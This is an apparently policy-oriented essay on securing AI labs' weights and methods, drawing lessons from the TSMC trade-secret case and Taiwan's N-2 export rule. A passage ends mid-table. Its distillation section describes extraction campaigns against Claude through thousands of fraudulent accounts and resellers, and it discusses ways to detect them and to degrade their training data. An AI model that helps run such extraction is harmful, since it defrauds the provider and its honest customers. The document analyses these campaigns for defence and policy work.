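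Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, recommends RAND's level 2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are targets and don't show which level the company has reached. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto computers cut off from other networks and required explicit approval for connections to the internet. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

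Outsiders have difficulty checking any of this. Gekker and colleagues rank protocols for auditing AI companies' security as the seventh most important priority, and specifications for top-tier security testing as the second most cost-effective. That suggests the field still has no agreed way to establish that a lab is at level 3. The paper discloses that three of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and audits, so some caution is due. Labs do hire outside testers, but readers can seldom tell from the labs' public commitments who tested which controls and what they found. A more useful statement would give the RAND level, the date, the tester's name and the controls that the lab hasn't finished.

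### The record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and no lab appears to have confirmed one since.

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later a copy was circulating on the open internet. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted a compressed version of a Mistral model, and the company's chief executive confirmed that it was genuine. RAND treats at least one of these leaks, and possibly both, as the irreversible loss of a model that was then among the best available. Both leaks seem to have come from outsiders whom the companies had trusted with the weights, so handing out fewer copies would have been the most relevant protection.

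The short record is weak evidence that weights are safe. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may never notice. A stolen chip recipe eventually shows up in chips that the owner can buy and examine, whereas an intelligence agency could run a stolen model in its own building for years.

### Distillation

Guarding the weights file does not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers it gets through the public service. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

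In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model while the campaign was under way, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

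The US government soon made the same charge. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of distilling American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known attack of this kind on it, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported. In July Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, to develop its Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

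On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. At the end of that month OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distilling models, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

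Anthropic has published the most figures. The table combines its figures from February, from its June letter to US lawmakers (as reported by Lawfare), and from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | – |
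| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The numbers rose steeply, although Anthropic probably also got better at detecting campaigns, and Alibaba's two periods overlap. The protections for the file don't help against these campaigns because the answers amount to so little data. If I guess that an average answer is 1,000 tokens long, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to about 600 gigabytes of text over three months, or roughly 0.6 megabits per second. The whole campaign would have stayed under the limit that delays Rowan's thief by 93 days.

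A per-account limit, which RAND's benchmark includes from level 3, doesn't help much either. Anthropic said in its letter that Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts between April and June. If the exchanges were spread evenly, each account had about 26 a day, which a busy programmer could exceed in a morning.

It is less clear how much the accused developers gained. According to The Next Web, the agencies' advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The advisory also says that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training excludes the cost of data it got through distillation. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in skills such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Large gains are therefore plausible, but the experiments don't show how good Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's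 Kimi would have been without Claude.

### The replies

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The two statements are compatible, since a company can distil its own models, but the second suggests that the ministry would not see much wrong with the practice anyway. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". None of the six companies in the American advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

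Some critics outside China call the complaint hypocritical, because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work without permission and argue that this is fair use, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. Others suspect Anthropic of trying to preserve its lead by encouraging tighter American rules on Chinese rivals. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and that the distinction between theft and standard practice is unclear.

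The accusers all have an interest in the outcome, and they haven't published the account records that would let outsiders check the attributions. Still, two competing labs and three government agencies have described similar conduct, so large campaigns probably took place. The evidence that Beijing was involved is much weaker. The advisory says only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't mean Beijing directed them.

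### Whether learning from outputs is theft

The closest parallel to distillation in the chip industry is a rival buying a chip, cutting it open and studying it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly permits this by excluding reverse engineering from its definition of "improper means". A distiller could argue that it, too, has bought a product and learned from it. Labs sell their models' answers to anyone who accepts the terms, so a single answer is hardly a secret.

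But the act does count misrepresentation as improper means, and creating thousands of accounts under false identities looks a lot like misrepresentation. A lab would still have to show that the distiller took a secret. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) offers some support. The defendants had used software to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a public website, and the federal appeals court for the southeastern United States held that the whole collection could be a trade secret even if anyone could look up an individual quote. A judge might apply this to millions of answers from a model, or might decide that an existing database is different from answers a model writes on request.

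A lab has a stronger claim to its models' hidden reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers. Labs often withhold this reasoning or show customers only a summary, and Anthropic and the American agencies say some campaigns were designed to obtain it.

Other areas of law offer limited help. Anthropic says the distillers broke its terms of service, but a developer that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to those terms. Copyright is a poor fit because American law requires a human author. Using stolen credit cards is a crime, but prosecuting it wouldn't stop anyone from using the resulting model. Just Security bases the argument for government action mainly on national security, particularly on keeping extracted capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. That argument applies whether or not distillation is theft.

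Distilling a model also differs from taking a chip apart because it gives the rival some of the model's ability directly, though the rival may never learn how the original lab produced it. A rival that dissects a chip still has to work out how to make it.

Congress faced a similar problem in 1984, when chipmakers complained that rivals were photographing their circuit layouts and reproducing them. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act gave layouts ten years of protection against copying, but allowed competitors to study a layout and use what they learned in an original design. A law on distillation could try to make the same distinction. The distinction would be harder to apply, because a judge can compare two circuit layouts, while a distilled model contains no recognisable piece of the original.

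### Making distillation harder

Labs have one advantage over chipmakers because they see every question sent to their models, while chipmakers can't see what happens to a chip after they sell it. According to its February post, Anthropic looks for large numbers of accounts sending similar requests aimed at the same narrow skill. It also shares technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers, and has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the types fraudsters had exploited most.

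Some campaigns don't produce the usual pattern. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the answers for training. Those requests were ordinary questions from real users. Developers also buy conversations that resellers have recorded. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to block than direct attacks. The lab has already answered the questions by the time the conversations are sold.

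The American agencies suggest that labs could subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. This would spoil the training data, but it poses a serious risk to honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 50,000 honest customers, who would then get worse answers with no way of finding out. Blocking suspected accounts openly is safer because honest customers can appeal, but it also alerts distillers, who can then open new accounts.

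The most reliable protection is not to sell the model. In September Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it had released to the general public. A lab that withholds a model gives up most of the revenue that would pay for the next one, so withholding makes sense only for a model that is unusually dangerous or for the few months before a wider release.

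## Binding suppliers and contractors

A lab that withholds its best model from the public still has to show parts of its work to other companies, which often own its data centre, make its chips or write its training data. Chipmakers have the same problem, because the companies that build their machines need to know what the machines have to do. In 2025 TSMC discovered that an employee of one such company had been collecting far more information than the company needed.

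### How TSMC controls its suppliers

A chipmaker can sue a supplier for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but it can't tell from the agreement whether the supplier is complying. TSMC therefore also requires suppliers to follow its information security rules, and it records their violations. Suppliers' employees who work in TSMC's buildings must follow standard procedures.

Since 2019 TSMC has done much of this work through its Supply Chain Security Association, a group drawn from all the departments that deal with suppliers. The association began holding monthly meetings in the third quarter of that year. Suppliers send senior managers in Taiwan, security staff and the salespeople responsible for the TSMC account. Attendees review each supplier's violations and its scores in two security assessments, one by TSMC and one by an outside rating firm. By March 2020 the association had completed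 ten improvement projects with critical suppliers, some of them to follow up on audits.

Outside ratings are usually based on what a scanner can detect from the internet, such as unpatched servers, so a supplier could score well while one of its employees photographs a customer's documents.

TSMC also trains suppliers. In August 2021 it began teaching six local firms how to manage trade secrets, free of charge. The course covers five topics, from choosing a strategy to handling litigation. In one part, TSMC warns that courts have punished many companies whose new employees brought secrets from a previous employer. Lee reported that by August 2025 TSMC also planned to market its registry system to companies in Europe and the United States.

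TSMC doesn't mention cancelling orders as a penalty in its description of the association, but it hardly needs to, because suppliers know that it spends more on chipmaking equipment than any other company in the world (Mochizuki and Wu, 2025, *TSMC secrets leak puts Japan's Tokyo Electron on hot seat*).

### The Tokyo Electron case

The Japanese company Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat, etch and clean silicon wafers. Before joining the marketing department of its Taiwan unit, Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC's Fab 12, trying to raise the share of chips that work. The unit wanted TSMC to choose more of its etching machines to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, Chen Li-ming repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about how etching machines were performing, and photographed what they showed him.

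TSMC has never explained exactly how it caught Chen Li-ming and his colleagues. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*, by the Taiwanese legal scholar 章 (2026), summarises press reports that they met at a Starbucks near the Hsinchu science park. A colleague would log in to TSMC's network with a valid password and display documents on a laptop for Chen to photograph. The login looked normal, and software on the laptop could not detect the phone. But the monitoring system reportedly raised an alert because the colleague turned the pages at a steady rhythm, unlike someone reading for work. The café's security cameras then confirmed that Chen was photographing the screen.

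Prosecutors say only that TSMC noticed "abnormal access" to confidential files. The company filed a criminal complaint on 8 July 2025, and investigators carried out searches between 25 and 28 July. Prosecutors charged Chen Li-ming and two TSMC engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, in August. They dropped the case against another engineer because he had not intended the information to be used abroad and TSMC had not filed a complaint against him.

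While checking whether the supplier had done enough to prevent the crime, prosecutors later found more TSMC secrets in its cloud storage. Chen Li-ming said they came from Chen Wei-chieh, who still worked at TSMC. According to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026), the material included TSMC's 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, which is more advanced than the 2-nanometre one. Lu Yi-yin, who worked at the supplier, had deleted image files that Chen Li-ming had made from TSMC's documents. When she found that the files had somehow reappeared, she told her employer, which told investigators.

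The court gave its verdict on 27 April 2026:

| Defendant | Role | Prosecutors' request | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer at the supplier | 14 years | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | A heavy sentence | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 7 years | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Employee of the supplier | – | 10 months, suspended |
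| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Supplier | NT$145 million, in two requests | NT$150 million, suspended |

Wu and Ko confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness, which helps explain their much shorter sentences. Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying and sending the files but denied breaking the National Security Act. Chen Li-ming committed five separate offences. The judge said his main motive was to improve his performance at work, according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years in TSMC trade*.

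The court fined the supplier's Taiwan unit NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years, on condition that the unit pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury within a year (Bruyas; Taipei Times, 2026). The unit would owe the fine itself only if it broke these conditions. It therefore pays NT$150 million in total, although some accounts incorrectly add the TSMC payment on top of the fine. The unit and its Japanese parent also reached a settlement with TSMC.

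The Taiwan unit said in May that it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling in TSMC*). Wu and Ko did not appeal either. On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, which made their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). Lu's appeal was still open then.

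### Why the sentences were so long

Taiwan's legislature amended the National Security Act in 2022 to punish the theft of "national core key technologies" more severely than the theft of ordinary trade secrets. The amendments took effect in December 2023, after the government published a list of 22 such technologies, according to Taipei Times (2023). The list includes methods, chemicals and equipment for making chips below 14 nanometres.

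Under the act, taking a core technology to use it abroad carries three to ten years in prison. Taking one for a foreign state, or for an organisation that such a state controls, is economic espionage, which carries five to twelve years and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million, according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). Prosecutors charged the engineers with the first offence because the technology was meant to help a private Japanese company.

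An owner can't stop a prosecution under either provision. Taiwanese companies have asked for that power, 章 notes, so that they could forgive minor participants in exchange for evidence against the organisers. The government refused, citing the national interest. The act does allow a shorter sentence for a defendant who identifies accomplices, and Chen Li-ming received some credit for naming Chen Wei-chieh.

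### Deterrence and detection

The harsher penalties didn't deter this group, who carried on for about a year and a half after the amendments took effect. That is only modest evidence against deterrence, because no court had yet convicted anyone under the new provisions. An engineer asked for the same favour today knows that two people are serving ten and six years. But the risk of getting caught probably matters more to most people than the length of the sentence, and this leak had run for up to two years before TSMC went to the authorities.

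TSMC's monitoring still did better than this delay suggests. It detected people who had valid passwords and didn't need to download anything, a kind of copying that device controls miss. Its logs also helped to convict Chen Wei-chieh, whom its alerts had apparently not exposed, after somebody gave investigators his name. In a detention order issued a month before the verdict, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026), listed TSMC's records of his account as evidence against him, along with his confidentiality agreement, chat messages and photographs of screens.

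He had tried to get rid of the other evidence. According to the order, he promptly replaced his phone and work computer when he learned of the investigation. A lab should therefore keep its access logs for several years, where the people recorded in them can't reach them, and keep old laptops for a while before scrapping them.

### The supplier's duty to supervise

Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit was liable under a rule that fines a company when an employee steals secrets in the course of his work, unless the company did its best to prevent the crime. Prosecutors never claimed that Tokyo Electron had ordered the theft, and the court found no organisational involvement. But prosecutors found only "general and cautionary internal rules" and no evidence of concrete precautions, according to Tom's Hardware, and the court agreed that the unit had supervised Chen Li-ming inadequately.

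The law doesn't define a company's best efforts, and businesses have complained about that. According to 章, they wanted prosecutors to have to prove that the company knew about the theft and profited from it, but the legislature didn't agree. In another Taiwanese case, summarised by TIPLO (2026), an employee used someone else's secrets in an internal presentation, and the company had again failed to take the necessary precautions. Having everyone sign a code of conduct once a year is not enough.

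Tokyo Electron's case suggests some precautions that suppliers might take. Its unit had hired an engineer from TSMC, its most important customer, and put him to work on winning TSMC's business. The unit could have asked where his information came from, since a marketing employee had no obvious reason to have hundreds of photographs of TSMC's screens. It could also have searched its own cloud storage for documents with a customer's markings. After the charges, the unit replaced its chairman, president and vice president, and the court gave it credit for cooperating and for introducing preventive measures.

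The monetary penalty alone was weak, since Tokyo Electron said the matter had no effect on its financial results, according to the Taipei Times. An American lab also can't count on a criminal court to apply Taiwan's rule, so it should write the duty to supervise into its contracts. The lab would then need to show only that the supplier had skipped an agreed precaution, not that the supplier's managers knew of the theft.

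### What a lab's suppliers can see

Labs depend on a different set of suppliers, and one form of confidentiality agreement won't suit them all.

| Supplier | What it may see | Obligation most likely to work | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Weights, training code and data on its machines | The lab holds the encryption keys; the host logs every visit by its staff | The size and timing of training runs |
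| Chip vendor | Speed measurements, crash reports, the lab's future needs | The vendor works from stand-in programs; separate teams serve rival labs | Roughly what the lab plans to build |
| Data-labelling firm | Task instructions, grading rules, answers from unreleased models | All work stays on the lab's own platform, and no worker gets a full set of tasks | Whatever workers remember or photograph |
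| Outside evaluator | Unreleased models and sometimes their hidden reasoning | Access through the lab's computers for a fixed period; a short list of what is confidential | Findings about risk, which the evaluator should be free to publish |
| Software library | Anything that the program containing it can read | Usually none, because there is no contract | Any malicious code that the lab fails to notice |

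For a lab, the closest equivalent to Tokyo Electron is a chip vendor. Tokyo Electron's chief executive has said that the company sees its customers' technology plans ten years ahead. Suppose a lab's training run is slow because the chips spend too long waiting for data. The vendor's engineers will want to see the program, which may contain Larch, the hypothetical method for reordering training data. The lab could instead send a program that moves the same amount of meaningless data in the same pattern. An engineer might need a few days to prepare this substitute, and sometimes the fault won't appear in it. The lab would then have to let a named vendor engineer look at the real code on the lab's premises.

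Data-labelling firms hire people to write questions, compare answers and grade a model's work, and the grading rules show these firms what the lab wants its next model to be good at. A rival that obtained 500 pages of rules for marking legal arguments would save months of work. Many labellers are freelancers who work at home, where a lab can't stop them from photographing their screens, so the lab should limit how much each person sees.

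A lab can also make leaks traceable by giving each worker a slightly different version of the same instructions. If a document has *k* places where either of two wordings would work, the lab can produce 2^*k* distinct versions, so thirteen such places are enough for 8,192 workers. A thief who paraphrases the document destroys the pattern, so the lab should also vary some of the content, such as the worked examples.

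Contracts and audits can't cover many of the software libraries that labs run, because volunteers publish much of this software free under licences that disclaim all liability. A lab has to protect itself by approving particular versions, testing updates on an isolated machine before using them, and running each library with as few permissions as possible. Approval and testing delay security fixes, which leaves the lab exposed for longer when a flaw is already public.

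A breach at Mercor in 2026 combined two of these risks. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce and grade training material for several leading labs. It linked the breach to malicious code that attackers had inserted into LiteLLM, an open-source library for sending requests to different companies' models. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. A lab could have vetted Mercor's staff and offices carefully and still missed this weakness, because it was in free software that Mercor had installed. Contracts with data firms should therefore cover the software on any machine that handles the lab's material.

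### Who can afford to walk away

TSMC is in a strong position because its suppliers need its orders. An invented supplier shows how much this adds to a fine. Suppose it makes $100 million a year in profit from one customer, and a serious breach would bring a $5 million fine and a 10% chance of losing that customer for three years. The expected loss of business is

0.1 × 3 × $100 million = $30 million

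or six times the fine. The threat is credible only if the customer can manage without the supplier. Even TSMC might struggle to replace Tokyo Electron, one of only a few companies that make such machines. In court it stressed that Tokyo Electron was a supplier and not a competitor, and said the secrets had gone no further than the Taiwan unit and its parent. It settled, and there has been no public sign that it cut its orders.

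A lab has this kind of power over a data-labelling firm, since it can usually move the work to another firm within weeks. It has much less over a cloud company, because moving a large training operation may take a year and is possible only if another provider has enough spare chips. The cloud company may also own part of the lab and compete with it. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it, and Google also trains rival models. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI.

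A cloud company that invests in a lab has a reason to protect the lab's secrets from outsiders, because its shares lose value if the secrets leak, but it has no such reason to keep them from its own researchers. A promise to keep its hosting and research businesses separate would help, but the lab would have difficulty detecting a breach. The lab is better off with protections that still work if the company breaks its promise, such as confidential computing with keys that the lab controls. Splitting the work between two cloud companies would improve the lab's bargaining position, but it would also put copies of the weights in more places. The lab could keep its most valuable weights with one host and use the other for less sensitive work.

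The best time for a lab to ask for security terms is before it signs a large contract or an extension, when the cloud company still has something to gain. Smaller labs might have more success asking for the same standard terms as everyone else, since a cloud company that has already built the controls for one customer can offer them to others at little extra cost.

### Contractors with several clients

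Chipmakers have shared suppliers for decades. Tokyo Electron sells to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so a machine it improved with TSMC's data could in principle have ended up in a Samsung factory. This indirect transfer to a rival may be a greater danger than the supplier's own use of the secrets, and it would be very hard to prove.

Keeping clients' work separate is harder in AI because a contractor's main product is often its staff's judgement. A specialist who writes grading rules for one lab in March can't forget them when another lab offers similar work in April, so the first lab's methods can leak without anyone stealing a file. A contractor with four leading labs as clients is also a more attractive target than any of their smaller suppliers, because a single break-in may yield information from all four.

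A supplier's ownership can also change. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company that also worked for Google and OpenAI. Both customers soon pulled back from Scale. They could stop sending it new work, but its managers already knew what the earlier projects had involved.

Exclusive contracts would solve most of this for data firms, but the lab would have to pay for their staff during quiet months. They are a bad idea for evaluators, because an evaluator with only one client depends on keeping that client happy. A fairer compromise for evaluators seems to be a separate team for each lab and a waiting period of a few months before anyone switches from one lab's work to another's.

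### A short set of contract terms

The following terms would suit a contract with a data-labelling firm or a chip vendor. Each includes a way to check compliance, because a promise that nobody can verify offers little protection before a lawsuit.

| The supplier agrees to | How the lab checks |
|---|---|
| Let only named people see the lab's material, and only for the agreed work | Compares the list with login records every month |
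| Keep the material on systems the lab controls | Plants marked files and has an auditor search the supplier's own storage for them |
| Send all technical requests through one logged channel | Has an employee make an improper request, and sees whether the supplier refuses it |
| Keep anyone who used to work at the lab off its account for a year, unless the lab consents | Matches its list of former staff against the supplier's team |
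| Staff rival labs' projects with different people | Hires an auditor who may see every client's team list but reports only overlaps |
| Report a suspected leak within 24 hours and preserve all devices and logs | Runs an unannounced drill once a year |
| Bind its subcontractors to the same terms, and list the software on relevant machines | Asks a sample of workers who pays them, and scans a sample of machines |
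| Accept a suspension of work and a fixed payment after a serious breach, with a reduction for prompt reporting | Agrees in advance who decides that a breach is serious |

The fourth term is much narrower than a non-compete because it applies to one customer's account and doesn't stop anyone from changing jobs. It would have kept Chen Li-ming off TSMC's business for his first year at Tokyo Electron, but it wouldn't have stopped him from seeing his friends. The reduction for prompt reporting matters because Lu deleted files before she came forward, and a supplier that expects the same penalty whether or not it reports promptly has good reason to keep quiet.

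Audits can rely on samples. Suppose 5% of the accounts at a supplier belong to people who have left or should never have had access. The chance that a random sample of 60 accounts includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only one of 400 workers is dishonest, the same sample has just a 15% chance of including that person's account. Audits are good at finding careless suppliers, but the lab needs access logs and marked documents to find spies.

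If the lab audits its five most sensitive suppliers twice a year, and each audit takes one person four weeks, the audits will take 40 weeks a year, which is nearly a full-time job. Suppliers will also have to spend time on the audits and will probably raise their prices. Small evaluators may not be able to afford them, so the lab should pay their costs or give them access only on its own machines, where there is much less to audit. Their contracts should also say that confidentiality doesn't cover evidence of danger.

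Audits fail when they turn into questionnaires. The supplier learns which answers score well, and the lab files them without anyone inspecting a server. A supplier that reports no violations year after year is a warning sign. When hundreds of people handle confidential material, somebody will have emailed a file to the wrong address, so a supplier that never reports such a mistake is either not looking for violations or hiding them.

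## Keeping the leading work at home

Contracts and audits are harder to enforce when the supplier, the building and the court are all in another country. TSMC avoids part of this problem by developing each new node in Taiwan and mass-producing it there first. It later builds factories abroad for nodes that its Taiwanese factories already run well. Engineers first get a process working in a "mother fab", and later factories copy its settings. On 8 December 2026 Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told the legislature that the mother fab for every advanced process would always be in Taiwan, according to 報新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026).

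The government supports this practice with the N-2 rule, a policy that chip technology used abroad should trail the best at home by two generations. At other times officials have talked about N-1, a one-generation gap.

### From two generations to one and back

The limits began with mainland China. Under guidelines from 2002, certain investments there go to a task force that may include the national security agencies, according to *Corporate Double Exposure* (Lee, 2025). TSMC's factory in Nanjing started making 16-nanometre chips in 2018. That year its Taiwanese factories moved to 7 nanometres, which was two generations ahead because the 10-nanometre node came in between.

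The record for the United States is less consistent. Two days after Donald Trump's election in November 2024, the economy minister, J.W. Kuo, said that TSMC could not currently make 2-nanometre chips abroad. The Taipei Times then described the legal limit as one generation. In January 2025, ten days before the inauguration, the economy ministry said TSMC was free to invest in 2-nanometre production in America, and the Taipei Times described the old limit as two generations. TVBS News (2025) reported that in March another minister confirmed that N-1 would apply to TSMC's latest American investment.

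Taiwan's legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation in April 2025. According to heise online's *Now official*, the premier said the change was essentially about TSMC and that the government wanted an N-1 rule, which would keep the company's overseas fabs at least one process generation behind those in Taiwan. By late 2025 officials had returned to a two-generation gap, which Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* described as a new export rule under consideration.

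The statute itself contains neither number. In the English text from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, Article 22 requires a company to get approval before it invests in certain countries, in certain industries or technologies, or above a certain amount. The ministry defines those categories by regulation. It may refuse an investment, or attach conditions, if the investment affects national security, harms the economy, interferes with Taiwan's treaty obligations or comes from a company with a serious unresolved labour dispute. It may also order a company to withdraw from an existing investment.

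That last power matters most to TSMC because the fines for skipping approval are small compared with its planned American investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even for repeat offences, the fines reach only NT$10 million (about $300,000), according to the Taipei Times.

In December 2026, legislator Liu Shu-pin asked for the legal basis of N-2. Wu conceded that the rule was unwritten. He called it a consensus with the industry and pointed out that his council has a representative on TSMC's board. The premier called it a tacit understanding. So the law in late 2026 requires approval, while the two-generation gap is a policy that the government and TSMC say they follow.

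### Whether TSMC is two generations ahead

The answer depends on what counts as a generation. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* noted that TSMC would soon have two flagship processes at once, N2P for ordinary devices and A16 for power-hungry computing, and that nobody had said which one the limit referred to. Wu has since offered a rule of thumb, which is to multiply the current node by 0.7:

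3 nm × 0.7 ≈ 2 nm, and 2 nm × 0.7 = 1.4 nm

On this count A16, a 1.6-nanometre process, is only part of a step, and the next full generation after 2 nanometres is A14.

| Process | Production starts in Taiwan | Production starts in Arizona | Taiwan's best node at that point | Arizona's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 2022 | Late 2024 | 3 nm | One generation |
| 3 nm | Late 2022 | 2027 (planned) | 2 nm, or 1.4 nm by Wu's dates | One or two |
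| 2 nm | Late 2025 | About 2028 (planned) | Probably 1.4 nm | Probably one |

The gap is now two generations, since Arizona makes 4-nanometre chips and Taiwan makes 2-nanometre ones. Wu argued that it will still be two when the Arizona factory starts making 3-nanometre chips, because Taiwan will begin 1.4-nanometre production in the second half of 2027. But TSMC has said that commercial production of its 1.4-nanometre process, A14, will start in 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). If TSMC's date is right, Arizona will probably be only one generation behind for a few months. Wu may have meant early trial production.

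The 2-nanometre node is a bigger problem for N-2. Wu said in 2024 that TSMC would make it in America in "more or less" 2028, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to launch 2nm process in U.S. in 'more or less' 2028* (2024) reported. To be two generations ahead by then, Taiwan would need a node of about 1 nanometre in production, but A14 will only just have started production.

American pressure has added many factories. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned US investment by $100 billion to $265 billion. *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) credits the increase to a trade deal announced in January. The added investment would bring the total to 12 advanced chip and packaging plants. TSMC was due to start installing equipment in its second Arizona factory in the last quarter of 2026 and in its third in September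 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). It broke ground on a fifth in December and plans to eventually make A14 chips in the US, according to *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (Evertiq, 2026).

TSMC still starts each new node in Taiwan, but the lag before the node moves overseas has shortened. The rule requiring that lag is unwritten, which makes it easy to relax. Liu complained that a rule without a legal basis or penalties would not keep TSMC in Taiwan if the island became unstable.

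### Secrets, jobs and leverage

Secrecy is only one of Taiwan's reasons for the rule. According to Lee, the legislative papers for the 2025 amendment mention preventing "the outflow of critical technologies". A foreign factory adds to that risk because it needs the whole process recipe and hundreds of engineers who know how to use it.

Taiwan also wants to keep jobs and investment, which is why a statute about technology lets the ministry turn down a company over a labour dispute. The legislative papers give the example of a company that closes a factory in bad faith and moves its capital abroad. TSMC's Arizona site should eventually employ more than 18,000 people, and some of that work might otherwise have gone to Taiwan.

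Keeping the leading work at home also gives Taiwan diplomatic leverage. Taiwanese politicians talk about a "silicon shield", the idea that other countries will help defend Taiwan because they can't do without its chips. A factory in Arizona weakens that leverage even if no documents leak from it.

A lab has no shield to maintain, and a government that wants AI jobs at home can pursue that itself. The lab's concern is security, and the record on whether location prevents theft is not very encouraging. N-2 gave no protection against insiders in the Tokyo Electron case, where the secrets all leaked in Taiwan at a time when TSMC was not making 2-nanometre chips anywhere else. Location did help afterwards, because Taiwanese prosecutors could search the suspects' homes and offices and arrest them.

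Keeping the leading work at home probably does more against a foreign government or a foreign host. Police in another country can't raid a factory that TSMC hasn't built there. A limit on foreign factories also partly fills a gap in Taiwan's other laws. Taiwan's government watchdog, 監察院 (the Control Yuan), found in March 2025 that protections for sensitive technology were spread over six kinds of law. An expert it consulted said that export controls cover technology connected with goods but not pure know-how and important data. The legislature had twice failed to pass a broader law because companies objected.

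### Four decisions for a lab

A chip factory can't run without its recipe, so a company that builds one abroad has to send the recipe, the machines and the skilled staff together. An AI lab can put finished weights in a foreign data centre without sending its training methods, and it can serve foreign customers without sending the weights or the methods abroad.

| Decision | What a foreign site would hold | Sensible starting point |
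|---|---|---|
| Where research staff sit | Training methods, in files and in people's heads | Keep existing offices, and give each one whole projects |
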